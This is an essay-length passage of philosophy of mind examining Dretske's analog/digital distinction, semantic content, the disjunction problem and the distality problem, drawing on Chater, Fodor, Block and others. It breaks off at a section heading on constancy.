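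Aydede and Güzeldere also consider how a state is built. A photograph and Dretske's buzzer, which sounds for exactly one kind of scene, carry the same information. But a system could work out from the parts of the photograph alone that the scene contained a cup, or that the cup was white, and it could not work this out from the buzz alone. They call the nested information in the photograph extractable. Sensory states carry at least some of their analog information in extractable form, while a simple concept, like the buzzer, carries none of it that way. Dretske's definition does not capture this difference, because it depends only on which information a state carries.

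What Aydede and Güzeldere call abstraction distance is, roughly, the amount of information lost between an experience and the concept a person acquires from it. They distinguish three kinds of concept:

| Kind of concept | Examples | What is lost between experience and concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Red | The exact shade, and almost nothing else |
| Perceptual | Square, triangle | Much detail about size, lines and corners, which remains available in experience |
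| Observational | Apple, robin | Far more, and the experience alone does not settle whether the concept applies |

A tomato's surface may include an exact shade, such as red₁₆, and others slightly different from it. Someone can see these differences when she looks at the tomato, but if she sees the same shades at different times, she may be able to say only that they are dark red. Her concept of dark red therefore covers a set of shades (red₁, red₂ and so on) and loses the differences between them. To recognise a square, by contrast, her visual system uses information about lines and corners that her concept of a square then leaves out.

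Whether a concept is sensory depends on how the system is built, not on the property the concept represents. Aydede and Güzeldere describe a device that shows a green light for any square and a red light for any circle, and loses all other information before the output. If the device could form concepts from these lights, its concept of a square would be sensory, like the human concept of red.

Their scheme weakens the link between thinking and digitalisation in one respect. Applying a colour concept loses almost no information, yet it is as much an act of thought as applying the concept of a robin. They also use other features to separate the two systems. For example, sensory states respond to what is present, whereas people can use concepts to think about absent things.

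The third row of the table also applies to the daffodil example. If observational concepts go beyond what experience alone settles, the child's experience may not by itself carry the information that the flower is a daffodil. It carries that information only in suitable surroundings, for instance where nothing that merely looks like a daffodil could be growing. Dretske assumes such surroundings when he says that the child already has the information.

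### Categories without concepts

Block defends a sharp border between perception and cognition, but he denies that classification begins in cognition. He uses "concept" to mean an element of thought that functions in reasoning, deciding and similar activities. He argues that infants have colour categories before they normally use any colour concepts.

The evidence that infants have colour categories comes from where they look. They lose interest in a colour they see repeatedly, and look longer at one that seems new to them. Anna Franklin and her colleagues used this to identify five categories in infants aged four to six months, roughly reddish, yellowish or brownish, greenish, bluish and purplish. Infants can often tell apart two shades in one category when they see them together, but they move their eyes faster and more accurately to a coloured disk when a category boundary separates its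 colour from the background's.

Block's evidence that young infants lack colour concepts comes from experiments by Teresa Wilcox in which one object passes behind a narrow screen and a different one comes out. Infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out than when the same thing happened behind a wider screen. At seven and a half months, they also reacted when a toy of one kind replaced another. They did not look longer when a red ball went in and a green ball came out until they were eleven and a half months old. The younger infants could see the colours, so Block infers that they did not normally use them in thought.

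Training could change this. Wilcox and her colleagues showed infants a red cup used for pouring salt and a green cup used for pounding a peg. Infants of nine and a half months reacted to the change from red to green after two such demonstrations, and infants of seven and a half months did so after three. Dretske's account of learning fits these results well, since the infants had been receiving the information about colour all along.

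The inference has weak points, several of which Block notes. Adults also miss colour changes when several objects pass behind screens at once. The experiments show at most that infants do not normally activate colour concepts, so infants may still have them. Nobody has reliably compared how well infants and adults see a colour as the same under different lighting, though the training results show that infants do this well enough to notice the colour change.

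If Block is right, Dretske was wrong to say that nothing corresponding to classification occurs until the cognitive system has extracted information from experience. But a category in perception need not be carried in digital form. In Block's example, points within one band of a rainbow look slightly different in shade but the same colour. An experience that carries both the exact shade and the colour carries the colour in analog form. The infants' categories would be digital in Dretske's sense only if some state in their visual systems carried the category and nothing more specific, and measurements of looking time cannot show whether any state does.

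### What remains if there are many conversions

Information alone does not single out any step in a chain of conversions. If each stage depends only on the one before it, it leaves open every possibility at the source that the previous stage left open, and more if information is lost. Suppose the speedometer's two highest tones switch on a light. At 43 mph, the pointer leaves only 43 mph possible, the tone leaves 25 to 49, and the light leaves 25 to 99. Each stage carries a different piece of information in digital form, and nothing in these ranges makes one of the conversions the beginning of thought. In the brain, the range of possibilities can also narrow again, because later stages combine sources. Dretske notes, for example, that vision uses signals about the body's tilt to register which way up things are.

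The claim that digitalisation as such separates thinking from perceiving therefore fails. A narrower claim survives: for a given property *F*, a creature's experience can carry the information that something is *F* before any of its states carries it in digital form. This is enough to explain how someone can see a daffodil without recognising it, and how she can learn to recognise daffodils without better eyesight. Sperling's results also stand, since they don't depend on how much the visual system has already classified by the time the marker appears.

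Dretske needs more than the loss of information to say which conversion produces a belief, as he concedes in his remarks about the speedometer. Block distinguishes perception from thought by the role of concepts in reasoning and by the format of perception, which he takes to be iconic, or picture-like in a broad sense. *Between Perception and Thought*, a reply to Block, objects that some cognition has the same format as some perception, so format at most separates propositional thought from perception and non-propositional cognition. It proposes instead to distinguish perception from cognition by whether a state depends on a present stimulus. That dependence is separate from how specific the state's information is. Someone remembering the playground with her eyes shut may recall much of its detail, while someone looking at it may judge only that there are many children.

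## Which of the many pieces of information in a state is its semantic content?

A theory of belief has to give each belief one content. One candidate is the information a state carries in digital form, because everything else the state carries about the same object is nested in it. But this information may not be unique, because a state can carry information about several objects. Chater imagines a cry of dismay as a bridge with a car on it collapses into a river. The cry might carry the information that the bridge has collapsed and that the car has plunged into the river, and nothing more specific about either. It would then carry two pieces of information in digital form, one about each object.

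### The definition

In chapter 7 of his 1981 book, Dretske therefore dropped the restriction to one object. On his definition, a structure S has the fact that *t* is *F* as its semantic content if and only if:

1. S carries the information that *t* is *F*, and
2. "*t* is *F*" is not nested in any other piece of information that S carries, whether about *t* or about anything else.

He says that a structure carries its semantic content in completely digital form.

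Suppose the car was certainly on the bridge and was bound to fall if the bridge did. The bridge's collapse then carries the information that the car fell, so the fact about the car is nested in the fact about the bridge. The reverse does not hold if the car could also have gone through the railing of an intact bridge. If the cry carries no information more specific than the collapse, its semantic content is that the bridge has collapsed.

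The same reasoning applies to squares and rectangles. Suppose the possible figures are a square, an oblong (a rectangle that is not square) and a circle, each in red or blue. Three states that respond to different figures have different semantic contents:

| The state occurs for | Semantic content | Some information nested in it |
|---|---|---|
| The red square only | It is a red square | It is a square; it is red |
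| Both squares | It is a square | It is a rectangle |
| Both squares and both oblongs | It is a rectangle | It is not a red circle |

The second state carries the information that the figure is a rectangle, but this is nested in the information that it is a square, so condition 2 excludes it as the state's semantic content. A state can have "it is a rectangle" as its semantic content only if it also occurs for oblongs, in which case it does not carry the information that the figure is a square.

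### Orders of intentionality

Philosophers call a state's content intentional when it depends on the meaning of the words that express it, and not only on what those words refer to. In Dretske's example, one man is both Dretske's cousin and Susan's husband. A signal can carry the information that the man is Dretske's cousin without carrying the information that he is Susan's husband.

Dretske's book distinguishes three orders of intentionality. A state can have the content that something is *F* without having the content that it is *G*, even when the two properties are connected. The orders differ in how close this connection can be.

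| Order | Connection between *F* and *G* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Everything that is *F* happens to be *G* | "Spherical" without "plastic", where all the spheres happen to be plastic |
| Second | By a law of nature, everything that is *F* is *G* | "Water" without "contains oxygen atoms" |
| Third | Being *G* follows from being *F* because of what the words mean | "Square" without "rectangle" |

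The information a signal carries has only the first order of intentionality, which even a thermometer's reading has, while beliefs have all three. A child, for instance, can believe that a tile is square without having the idea of a rectangle. Adams explains the third order using disjunctions in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*. Any signal that carries the information that *p* also carries the information that *p or q*, but a signal that means *p* need not mean *p or q*.

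Semantic content, as Dretske defines it, can have all three orders. Information lacks the second and third because a signal cannot carry one piece of information without carrying everything nested in it. A state with semantic content also carries this nested information, but Dretske does not count it as part of the content.

### Properties that always go together

This method works when the nesting runs in one direction, as it does from "water" to "contains oxygen atoms". But some properties always occur together. By a law of nature, for example, whatever is water is H₂O and vice versa, so each piece of information is nested in the other. Condition 2 then excludes both, which is one of several formal faults Chater finds in the definition. Even a definition that admitted both would not explain how people who had never heard of chemistry could believe that a glass contained water without believing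 that it contained H₂O.

Dretske replies in chapter 9 of the book that concepts differ in structure as well as in the information they carry. The concept of H₂O is complex because it has the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen as parts, so nobody can have it without having those. The concept of water can be simple, with no such parts. The two beliefs therefore differ in structure, although the same information corresponds to both.

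The reply handles this example well, but it means that information alone does not distinguish the two beliefs. It also does not help when both concepts are simple. Suppose someone learns to recognise salt by taste and, separately, by the look of its crystals, but never realises that they are the same substance. She may believe that a jar contains the substance she knows by sight and doubt that it contains the one she knows by taste. If both concepts are simple and correspond to salt, they have the same content, and neither has parts that could distinguish them. Dretske could say that she has two structures with one content, but he would then need something besides content and composition to explain why she accepts one belief and not the other.

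### Why semantic content is always true

By condition 1, a structure has the semantic content that something is a bird only if it carries the information that the thing is a bird. A structure can carry that information only if the thing is a bird, so semantic content cannot be false. Because beliefs can be false, a belief's content cannot simply be the semantic content of the state the person is in at the time.

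Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argues that the difficulty affects causal theories of representation in general. Suppose a symbol's truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true, is whatever caused the symbol. Since a cause must have occurred, the truth condition is satisfied and the symbol is true. On such a theory, a symbol would have a truth condition only when it was true, and it is hard to see how anyone could believe something false.

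Dretske responded by distinguishing a type of structure from its instances. He compares such a structure to the blue ink on a map, which means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch where there is only dry land, the patch carries no information about water there, but it still means water because it belongs to a type with that job. Since nobody assigns jobs to structures in the brain, Dretske proposed that they acquire them through learning.

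### The learning period

When a child learns what a bird is, her teachers show her birds and other things, and tell her when she is right and wrong. If the lessons succeed, some type of structure in her brain comes to respond to the information that a thing is a bird. In Dretske's account, the structure carries that information in completely digital form during this learning period, and the type acquires its content. Afterwards, he writes, the type "acquires a life of its own", and its later instances have the same content whether or not they carry the information. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because the aeroplane has produced an instance of the structure that means "bird".

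In a passage that Fodor quotes, Dretske says that teachers take care during lessons to make the signals strong enough to deliver the information. A teacher shows the child a robin close up and in good light, where nothing else would look the same. After the lessons, a dark shape at dusk can trigger the same structure, although the light from it does not carry the information that it is a bird.

Even a true belief need not carry the information that it is true. Dretske describes a person so gullible that he would believe there were three elephants in someone's backyard if a neighbour told him so. When he sees the elephants, he knows that they are there, because that information has caused his belief. But his belief does not carry that information, since a neighbour's lie would have produced the same belief. A belief therefore gets its content from the history of its type, not from the information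 a particular instance carries.

In Dretske's sense, a structure responds to a piece of information only if the properties of the signal that carry the information cause the response. Suppose a friend has arranged to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. This pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived. If the pattern causes someone to believe that the friend is there, the information causes the belief. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but the information that the friend has arrived doesn't cause the fright, because any knocks about as loud would have had the same effect.

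This lets Dretske explain why the child who learns what water is acquires the concept of water and not the concept of oxygen, even though the signals carry both pieces of information. He proposes to test her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she has learned the concept of water, she will not call either of them "water". If she had been responding to the information that oxygen is present, she would have accepted them too, because the signals from them also carry that information.

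The test shows that her concept is narrower than "contains oxygen", but not that it is exactly "water". A child who had never met other clear liquids might also call white vinegar "water" if she could not smell it. Dretske allows for this when he says that she acquires the concept of water "or some approximation thereto", which later experience can refine. But if a child's concept can be broader than the one her teachers meant to teach, we need a way to determine how much broader it is. The same question arises about the child who calls an aeroplane a bird.

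### Fodor's objection

Fodor objects that Dretske has no principled way to say when the learning period ends. Children do not stop learning at a definite moment, after which their responses count as errors rather than part of their training. Without such a moment, it is arbitrary to say that birds fix the structure's content and that the aeroplane merely triggers the structure.

His second objection would apply even if the period had a clear end. Suppose that no aeroplane passed during the child's lessons. If one had, the structure would presumably have responded to it, just as it does now. This matters because whether a structure carries a piece of information depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. If an aeroplane could have triggered the structure during the lessons, the probability that the thing was a bird, given the structure, was less than 1. The structure therefore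 carried at most the information that the thing was a bird or an aeroplane. If that is its content, the child who responds to an aeroplane makes no mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this difficulty, now known as the disjunction problem, to Fodor's paper. In its main example, dogs normally cause a certain state in someone's brain, but a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. A causal theory has to explain why the state means "dog", which makes the response to the fox an error, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it correct.

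One reply on Dretske's behalf is that if an aeroplane had passed during the lessons, the teacher would have told the child that it was not a bird, and the lessons would have continued until the structure no longer responded to aeroplanes. The structure's content would then depend on what the training would have produced if it had covered such cases. This seems a reasonable description of teaching, but it cannot explain how concepts began, because the teacher already has the concept of a bird. Some learning needs no teacher. For example, a cat that stalks a decoy gets no meal, and the failure may change how it responds to decoys. But no training covers every case, and this reply makes the content depend on corrections that never took place.

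Dretske might also say that aeroplanes were not a relevant possibility during the lessons. He treats some possibilities as fixed when he calculates what information a signal carries, and if the lessons took place in an aviary, he could reasonably exclude aeroplanes. The structure would then carry the information that the thing was a bird. But with aeroplanes excluded, "it is a bird" and "it is a bird or an aeroplane" leave the same possibilities open. Each is nested in the other, so the definition gives no way to choose between them. He could appeal to chapter 9 and argue that a content with "or" in it requires a complex concept, whereas the child's is simple. That would exclude "bird or aeroplane", but not "winged thing", which needs no "or" and may fit the same possibilities in the aviary.

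Fodor's second objection therefore succeeds against the theory as Dretske stated it in 1981. A learning period can explain how a structure keeps its content when a later instance misfires, but not why the content was "bird" in the first place. The learning period also does not apply to innate concepts, which Dretske allows for and which would have to acquire their content in some other way.

### Dretske's change of view in 1988

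Adams reports that, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave up the idea that content is fixed within a learning period. Dretske replaced it with a condition on why a structure affects behaviour. Suppose a structure C in an animal's brain indicates, or carries the information, that something is *F*, and C causes some movement. C means *F* when the fact that C indicates *F* explains why C causes the movement.

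Suppose a pigeon gets food if it pecks a key when a red light is on, and some structure in its brain indicates that the light is red. Because pecking brings food only when the light is red, training connects this structure to pecking. The structure now causes pecking because the structure indicated red. If an orange light later triggers the structure and the pigeon pecks without getting food, the structure still means red, so it has misrepresented the light. Learning is still part of the theory because it connects the structure to the movement, but whether a response counts as an error no longer depends on when learning ended.

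The change helps with the disjunction problem. Suppose an orange light would have triggered C during training, although none appeared. Pecking at an orange light would have brought no food, so the connection between red and food explains why C came to control pecking, in a way that "red or orange" does not. But C can mean red only if it indicated red, and on the strict definition it did so only if orange lights were not among the possibilities. Dretske still has to say which possibilities count. His account is also easier to apply to a pigeon's pecking than to a person's belief that dinosaurs had feathers, which may never have guided any rewarded movement.

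Fodor proposed a different solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later work. On his theory, the child's structure means "bird" because aeroplanes would not cause it if birds did not, while birds would still cause it if aeroplanes did not. Adams points out that this theory does not use the notion of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger it.

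Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, also bases content on information but does not require a probability of 1. On this account, a representation's content is the item in the environment that shares the most mutual information with it, which is the average amount of information one carries about the other. The representation's present role in an ability, such as recognising faces, limits which items are candidates. This role does not depend on the representation's history, so the account requires no learning period.

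Mutual information is an average, so it allows for some errors. Suppose that a child sees 100 things, each equally likely, of which 40 are birds, 10 are aeroplanes and 50 are neither, and that "bird" and "bird or aeroplane" are the only candidates for the content of her structure. If the structure responds to every bird and to 2 of the aeroplanes, it shares about 0.85 bits with whether the thing is a bird and 0.66 bits with whether it is a bird or an aeroplane. Its content is therefore "bird", and its two responses to aeroplanes are errors. If it responds to all 10 aeroplanes instead, it shares 0.61 bits with the first and 1 bit with the second, so its content becomes "bird or aeroplane". Mutual information can therefore account for occasional mistakes, but systematic ones count as mistakes only if the structure's role has already excluded "bird or aeroplane" from the candidates.

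## Does the definition pick out exactly one content?

Dretske dropped the restriction to one object so that a structure would have a single semantic content. Chater argues that the resulting definition, read literally, never lets a fact about the source be a signal's content. His revised definition gives every informative signal a content, but several facts can qualify equally. He also argues that the result depends on which possible states of the source and the signal one lists.

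### What a signal carries about itself

Condition 2 of the definition requires that a structure's semantic content not be nested in any other information the structure carries. Suppose that an observer shouts "Heads!" when and only when a coin lands heads. The semantic content of the shout ought to be that the coin landed heads. But the shout also carries the information that the observer shouted, since the probability that he shouted is 1 given the shout and was less than 1 before the toss. His shout guarantees that the coin landed heads, so the fact about the coin is nested in the fact that he shouted. Condition 2 therefore excludes the fact about the coin as the shout's semantic content.

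The argument applies to any signal. Suppose a signal consists in an object *a* being in state *Z*, and it carries the information that *b* is *Y*. The signal also carries the information that *a* is *Z*, and "*b* is *Y*" is nested in "*a* is *Z*", so "*b* is *Y*" fails condition 2.

This leaves only the fact that the signal has occurred, which also fails in the coin example. The shout and the coin's landing heads guarantee each other, so each fact is nested in the other. Condition 2 therefore excludes both, and the shout has no semantic content.

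The obvious remedy, which Chater considers insufficient, is to ignore the information a signal carries about its own state. Dretske could reasonably say he intended this all along, since a theory of content is supposed to explain how a state can be about something else.

### The leaning cards

Chater imagines two playing cards that lean against each other in an upside-down V. If either falls, the other does too, so the left card is up exactly when the right card is. An observer always shouts out the state of the left card and is never wrong. A shout of "Left card up" therefore carries two pieces of information, one about each card, and each is nested in the other. Condition 2 excludes both, although neither is about the observer or the shout. Because of the same fault, the condition excluded both "water" and "H₂O" as contents.

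Chater compares the fault to a bad definition of the biggest number on a list. If a number is biggest only when no other entry is at least as large, the list 2, 5, 9, 9 has no biggest number, because each 9 disqualifies the other. Calling a number biggest when it is at least as large as every other entry fixes this, and both 9s then qualify. Chater changes Dretske's definition in the same way. On his version, "*t* is *F*" is a semantic content of a signal if the signal carries that information and all the other information it carries is nested in *t*'s being *F*.

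The shout about the cards now has two semantic contents, that the left card is up and that the right card is up. If Fred loses a bet exactly when the coin lands heads, the contents of the shout "Heads!" include that the coin landed heads, that Fred lost, and that both happened. The fact that the observer shouted is also a content, unless we ignore information about the signal itself. Semantic content is therefore unique only up to tracking, meaning that all the contents of a signal track one another and any fact that tracks one of them is also a content.

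Chater points out that his repaired definition is Dretske's definition of digital form without the words "about *s*". Dretske presented completely digital form as a refinement of digital form, whereas Chater treats completely digital form as the basic notion and derives digital form by adding a restriction to one object.

### What the repair loses

Facts that track each other leave the same possibilities open, so the repaired definition does pick out a single set of possibilities. This is enough for a speedometer, since it makes no difference whether we describe the range in miles or kilometres per hour. A theory of belief needs finer distinctions, because someone who can see only the left card may believe that it is up and have no opinion about the right card, or not know there is one.

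Dretske can break this tie because he holds that a structure responds to a piece of information only if the properties that carry it cause the response. If the observer watches the left card and never looks at the right one, light from the left card makes him shout. This seems to give the correct answer, although the light between the card and his eye also causes the shout and needs separate treatment. But only the causal requirement singles out the left card, because the information about the right card is just as specific.

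A second loss is easier to see if we put the repair in the notation of propositional logic, as Chater does. Let A be a set of background statements, including those that connect the signal with the source, and let *p* be the statement that the signal has occurred. The signal carries *q* if *q* follows from A and *p* together, but not from A alone. It carries *q* in completely digital form if *p* also follows from A and *q* together, but not from A alone. The signal and the fact must therefore each guarantee the other, given A.

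Few ordinary signals meet the second requirement. In another of Chater's examples, a lookout watches the coast at night and waves a lamp when he sees anything suspicious. If he is always awake, he waves the lamp exactly when something suspicious happens. If he sometimes dozes off, something suspicious can happen without a wave. A wave then also carries the information that he is awake, which is not nested in the information about the coast. The content of the wave becomes "something suspicious is happening and the lookout is awake".

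The child who has learned the concept of a bird is in the same position as the lookout. The structure in her brain responds to birds only when her eyes are open, so its response also carries the information that her eyes are open. The repaired definition would make this part of the structure's content, but it is hardly part of what she believes when she believes that something is a bird.

Chater deals with such cases by choosing a list of relevant facts and ignoring information about anything else. A customs officer cares only about the coast, so relative to the officer's list the wave carries "something suspicious is happening" in digital form, even if the lookout sometimes sleeps. The lookout's wife may care whether he is awake, and relative to her list the wave carries the same information in analog form. But if the lookout waves madly when and only when the smugglers are about to land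 with knives between their teeth, a mad wave carries "the smugglers are about to land" in analog form even relative to the officer's list.

Chater proves that, on any such list, a signal that carries some relevant information carries some of it in digital form. Two relevant facts, each of which may or may not hold, give 2² = 4 combinations. Apart from its wording, a statement about these facts is fixed by the combinations in which it is true, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different statements. With *M* facts there are 2 to the power 2^*M*. Since this number is finite, we can take all the statements that follow once the signal has arrived and join them with "and". Everything relevant that the signal carries is nested in the resulting statement, so the signal carries that statement in digital form.

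The statement may, however, be a long conjunction about several objects. Suppose a lamp lights when and only when two separate coins both land heads. If each content must be about a single coin, as Dretske's form "*t* is *F*" suggests, then neither "the first coin landed heads" nor "the second coin landed heads" is nested in the other. Leaving aside the information the lamp carries about itself, Dretske's definition then gives it two contents, while Chater's gives it only one, that both coins landed heads.

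Chater also offers a way to restore strict uniqueness, by identifying semantic content with the whole set of statements that newly follow from a signal, since there is only one such set. But for a signal that a figure is a square, the set contains both "it is a square" and "it is a rectangle". Dretske introduced semantic content to separate these two statements, so the proposal makes the content unique but loses that distinction.

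### Which information is about the cup?

A theorist chooses which facts to list as relevant. Dretske's phrase "about *s*" would be better if it could limit which information counts without such a choice. Someone who says "The cup has coffee in it" also reveals information about his accent, mood and health. Dretske can exclude this information because it is about the speaker, not the cup.

Chater replies that the remark carries much more information about the cup, including that the speaker has noticed it and is talking about it loudly. If the speaker is 40 miles from Glasgow, the remark also carries the information that somebody is talking about the cup 40 miles from Glasgow. None of this is nested in the cup's having coffee in it. If these facts count as facts about the cup, the remark carries "the cup has coffee in it" in analog form, and Dretske's first example of digital form fails.

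Denying that such facts are really about the cup causes a problem for belief. On Dretske's definition, the information that a signal carries in digital form must also be about *s*. If "somebody is talking loudly about the cup" is not about the cup, no signal can carry it in digital form as a fact about the cup. Dretske requires digital form for belief, so Chater infers that nobody could believe it either, but anyone within earshot can.

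Whatever we exclude, we surely have to keep an object's physical properties, such as its weight and shape. Chater and Jerry Seligman devised a case in which even these cause trouble. Robin says "The black box is a tape recorder" while the box is recording him. His words leave its tape in a particular magnetic state, which is a physical property of the box. Since that state depends on what he says and how he says it, his remark carries the information that the box has this property. This is more specific than the information that the box is a tape recorder, so the remark carries the latter in analog form, even though it looks like a clear case of digital form. If the machine had been switched off, the remark would have carried that information in digital form.

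It would be odd if the form of Robin's information depended on a switch that he may not know about. One could reply that the state of the tape is an effect of his remark, and that we should count only facts that would have held even if he had said nothing. This would exclude the state of the tape and the loud talk about the cup. It would still permit information about the future, which Dretske allows when he says that a barometer depends indirectly on the coming weather.

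The reply does not cover every case. The man who mentions the coffee had noticed the cup before he spoke, so his remark would still carry that further fact about the cup. And if Robin says "The box is recording my voice", what he says is true only because he is speaking, so the rule would exclude the fact he is stating. According to Chater, the problem arises because utterances can affect the things they describe, and he notes that mental states can too. For example, a person's thought that she is blushing can make her blush more deeply.

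### The truthful poisoner

Chater concludes that we have to specify which properties of an object count each time we ask what a signal carries in digital form. This means choosing an idealisation, which is a list of possible states for the source and another for the signal. He shows how much the answer depends on this choice by working through four idealisations of Bill, the truthful poisoner.

The cup may be the full one Bill has just brought or the empty one he drank from earlier, and his guest cannot see into it. If Bill has poisoned it, he has reason to be nervous either way, because someone is about to collapse: the guest if the cup is full, or Bill if it is empty. When the guest asks whether the cup has coffee in it, Bill answers with a faltering "yes".

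| States listed for the cup | States listed for the answer | What the answer leaves open about the cup | Form in which it carries "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, no coffee | "Yes", "no" | Coffee | Digital |
| Poisoned coffee, unpoisoned coffee, poisoned dregs, unpoisoned dregs | "Yes", "no" | Poisoned or unpoisoned coffee | Digital |
| Coffee, no coffee | Faltering "yes", normal "yes", faltering "no", normal "no" | Coffee | Digital |
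| Poisoned coffee, unpoisoned coffee, poisoned dregs, unpoisoned dregs | Faltering "yes", normal "yes", faltering "no", normal "no" | Poisoned coffee | Analog |

Only the last row lists both the poison and the tone of Bill's voice, so the answer can carry information about the poison only in that row. If the four states of the cup are equally likely, the answer carries 1 bit about the cup in each of the first three rows and 2 bits in the last.

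The third row also shows how digital form differs from completely digital form. A faltering "yes" carries no more specific information about the cup than that it contains coffee, so it carries that information in digital form. But coffee in the cup does not guarantee a faltering "yes", since Bill might have said "yes" in his normal voice. So on Chater's repaired definition, that the cup contains coffee is not the semantic content of the answer, unless we ignore the information the answer carries about itself.

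Longer lists do not always turn digital form into analog. If we add the colour of the cup, and Bill's words and voice do not depend on it, his answer still carries the same pieces of information in the same forms. If we add the possibility that Bill is lying, his answer no longer carries the information that there is coffee in the cup, in either form. Whenever the answer carries some information about the cup, there is a most specific piece, such as "poisoned coffee" in the fourth row, and the choice of lists affects which piece this is.

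Chater considers avoiding the choice by using a single list that includes every difference in the world, and argues that this "one true idealisation" would not help Dretske. As the list includes more differences, an utterance carries more information beyond what the speaker meant to say, until hardly any utterance carries its ordinary meaning in digital form. Chater therefore rejects a privileged list and holds that a signal carries information in analog or digital form only relative to an idealisation.

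### Can Dretske settle which possibilities count?

The best reply available to Dretske begins from his account of channel conditions, the background conditions that we hold fixed when we ask what a signal carries. In his 1983 summary, he compares judging what a signal carries with judging whether a container is empty. If dust, molecules and radiation count as things, no pocket or refrigerator is ever empty. But once we have agreed what counts as a thing, the answer depends only on the contents, so we may not call a full refrigerator empty. Dretske admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed. He finds the same element in our concepts of knowledge and perception, so he does not regard it as an objection to basing them on information.

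This is a good answer to a sceptic who claims that no signal ever carries information because something could always go wrong. It is less effective against Chater, because holding a condition fixed removes a possibility, such as a broken spring in a voltmeter, while Chater's difficulty is how finely to divide the possibilities that remain. Bill sometimes poisons the coffee and sometimes does not, and his voice depends on which he has done. Neither is a stable background condition, so Dretske has no reason to hold either fixed.

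The receiver's prior knowledge does not settle the matter either. The psychologist R. N. Haber, in a 1983 commentary on Dretske that Chater quotes, blamed the failure of information theory in psychology on its neglect of what the recipient already knows. Dretske's definition allows for this knowledge, as in the case of the peanut, and he adds that we can account for it by applying the definition again to the signals that supplied it. But two guests may know exactly the same things about Bill and his cups, and their knowledge does not determine whether his tone of voice belongs on the list.

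Another of the 1983 commentaries, *Probability and information* by the philosopher Suppes, shows that fixed conditions can affect the content itself. Suppes objects that Dretske's requirement of probability 1 applies to "an idealized world" and not to real measurement. Physicists have worked since the eighteenth century with a theory of unavoidable errors, and they report the likely size of the error with the result. Dretske says that an attendant who reads a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replies that the attendant knows at most the reading.

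Suppose the gauge reads 50 and the true pressure is normally distributed around that reading with a standard deviation of one unit. The pressure then has about a 95 per cent chance of being between 48 and 52, and about a 99.7 per cent chance of being between 47 and 53. No finite range reaches 100 per cent, so strictly the gauge carries no information that places the pressure within finite limits. Dretske can treat large errors as irrelevant, but the most specific information then depends on which errors he ignores. If he ignores errors of more than two units, it is that the pressure is between 48 and 52. If he ignores only errors of more than three, it is that the pressure is between 47 and 53. The "pragmatic element" then determines which piece of information the gauge carries in digital form.

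Suppes would give up the requirement of probability 1. He accepts that a signal might then carry two pieces of information without carrying both together, and that information decays as it passes along a chain. Both seem acceptable in a theory of evidence, but a theory that looks for the most specific piece cannot accept the first. Suppose a signal leaves open ten equally likely speeds, 40 to 49 mph, and a probability of 0.9 is enough for carrying information. For any nine of those speeds, the signal then carries the information that the actual speed is among them. There are ten such pieces of information, none is nested in another, and no speed belongs to all ten. Dretske therefore needs probability 1 to ensure that there is a single most specific piece.

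The second part of the reply appeals to what a system is for. Dretske called the speedometer's pointer analog relative to the information that the system "is designed to communicate", namely which gear to use. Bill uses his words to tell his guest whether there is coffee in the cup, and nobody designed his voice to falter when he has added poison. If we list only the states that Bill's answer is meant to distinguish, the answer carries "coffee" in digital form. Robin likewise makes the remark about the black box to say what kind of machine it is, whatever happens to the tape. Appealing to purpose gives the ordinary verdict in both cases, and it relies on facts about speakers and their purposes that a theorist can't make up.

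The difficulty is that the content now depends mostly on the purpose. Once we have reduced the list for the cup to "coffee" and "no coffee", Bill's "yes" can carry only one piece of information about the cup, so we don't need specificity to pick out the content. We still need it for the gears, since the third tone carries both "25 to 49 mph" and "below 50 mph". But even there, "25 to 49 mph" is a possible answer only because of the choice of four ranges.

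Utterances and instruments get their purposes from people who already have thoughts, so Dretske can't use these purposes to explain thought. For structures in the brain, he needs a purpose that doesn't come from a thinker, and in 1981 he looked for it in learning. In lessons about birds, a child is rewarded for separating birds from other things, which is a reason to list "bird" and "not a bird" and to leave out the time of day. But if the lessons don't also determine whether aeroplanes are on the list, the same structure may have the content "bird" on one list and "bird or aeroplane" on another.

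## Is the content about the distant object or about a nearer link in the chain?

Lessons about birds may give a reason to list "bird" and "not a bird" as the possibilities that matter. But a bird affects the child's brain only through the light that reaches her eyes and forms a pattern on the retina. Suppose the structure in her brain occurs only when one particular pattern is on her retina, and only a bird could have produced that pattern. By the Xerox principle, the structure then carries information about both the pattern and the bird. The information about the bird is nested in the information about the pattern, but not the other way round, because the same bird in another posture would have produced a different pattern. Condition 2 of Dretske's definition therefore excludes the bird, and the structure's semantic content is about the retina.

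Ignoring the information a signal carries about its own state, as with the observer's shout, does not solve this problem. It rules out only the last link in the chain, so the content is then about the link just before it.

Philosophers call this the distality problem. It also affects theories that do not appeal to the most specific information. Garson illustrates it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a mental representation is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause thoughts of cows, but so do cow-shaped patterns on the retina.

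### Bells, buttons and eardrums

In chapter 6 of his 1981 book, Dretske asks why someone who hears a doorbell hears the bell and not the button or his own eardrum. The person's experience carries the information that the bell is ringing, that someone is pressing the button, and that his eardrum is vibrating. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on the Brains blog, quotes the passages.

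To exclude the button, Dretske distinguishes primary from secondary representation. The experience carries information about the button only because the button is linked to the bell. A short circuit would break that link without affecting the information about the bell. The experience therefore gives the bell primary representation and the button secondary representation. If the button were so rusty that it squeaked, the listener could hear it directly, whether or not it was connected to the bell.

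The same test seems to favour the eardrum over the bell. If a recording played through headphones moves the eardrum exactly as the bell would, the experience still carries information about the eardrum but none about the bell. Dretske saw this difficulty and needed another argument to exclude the eardrum.

### The answer from constancy

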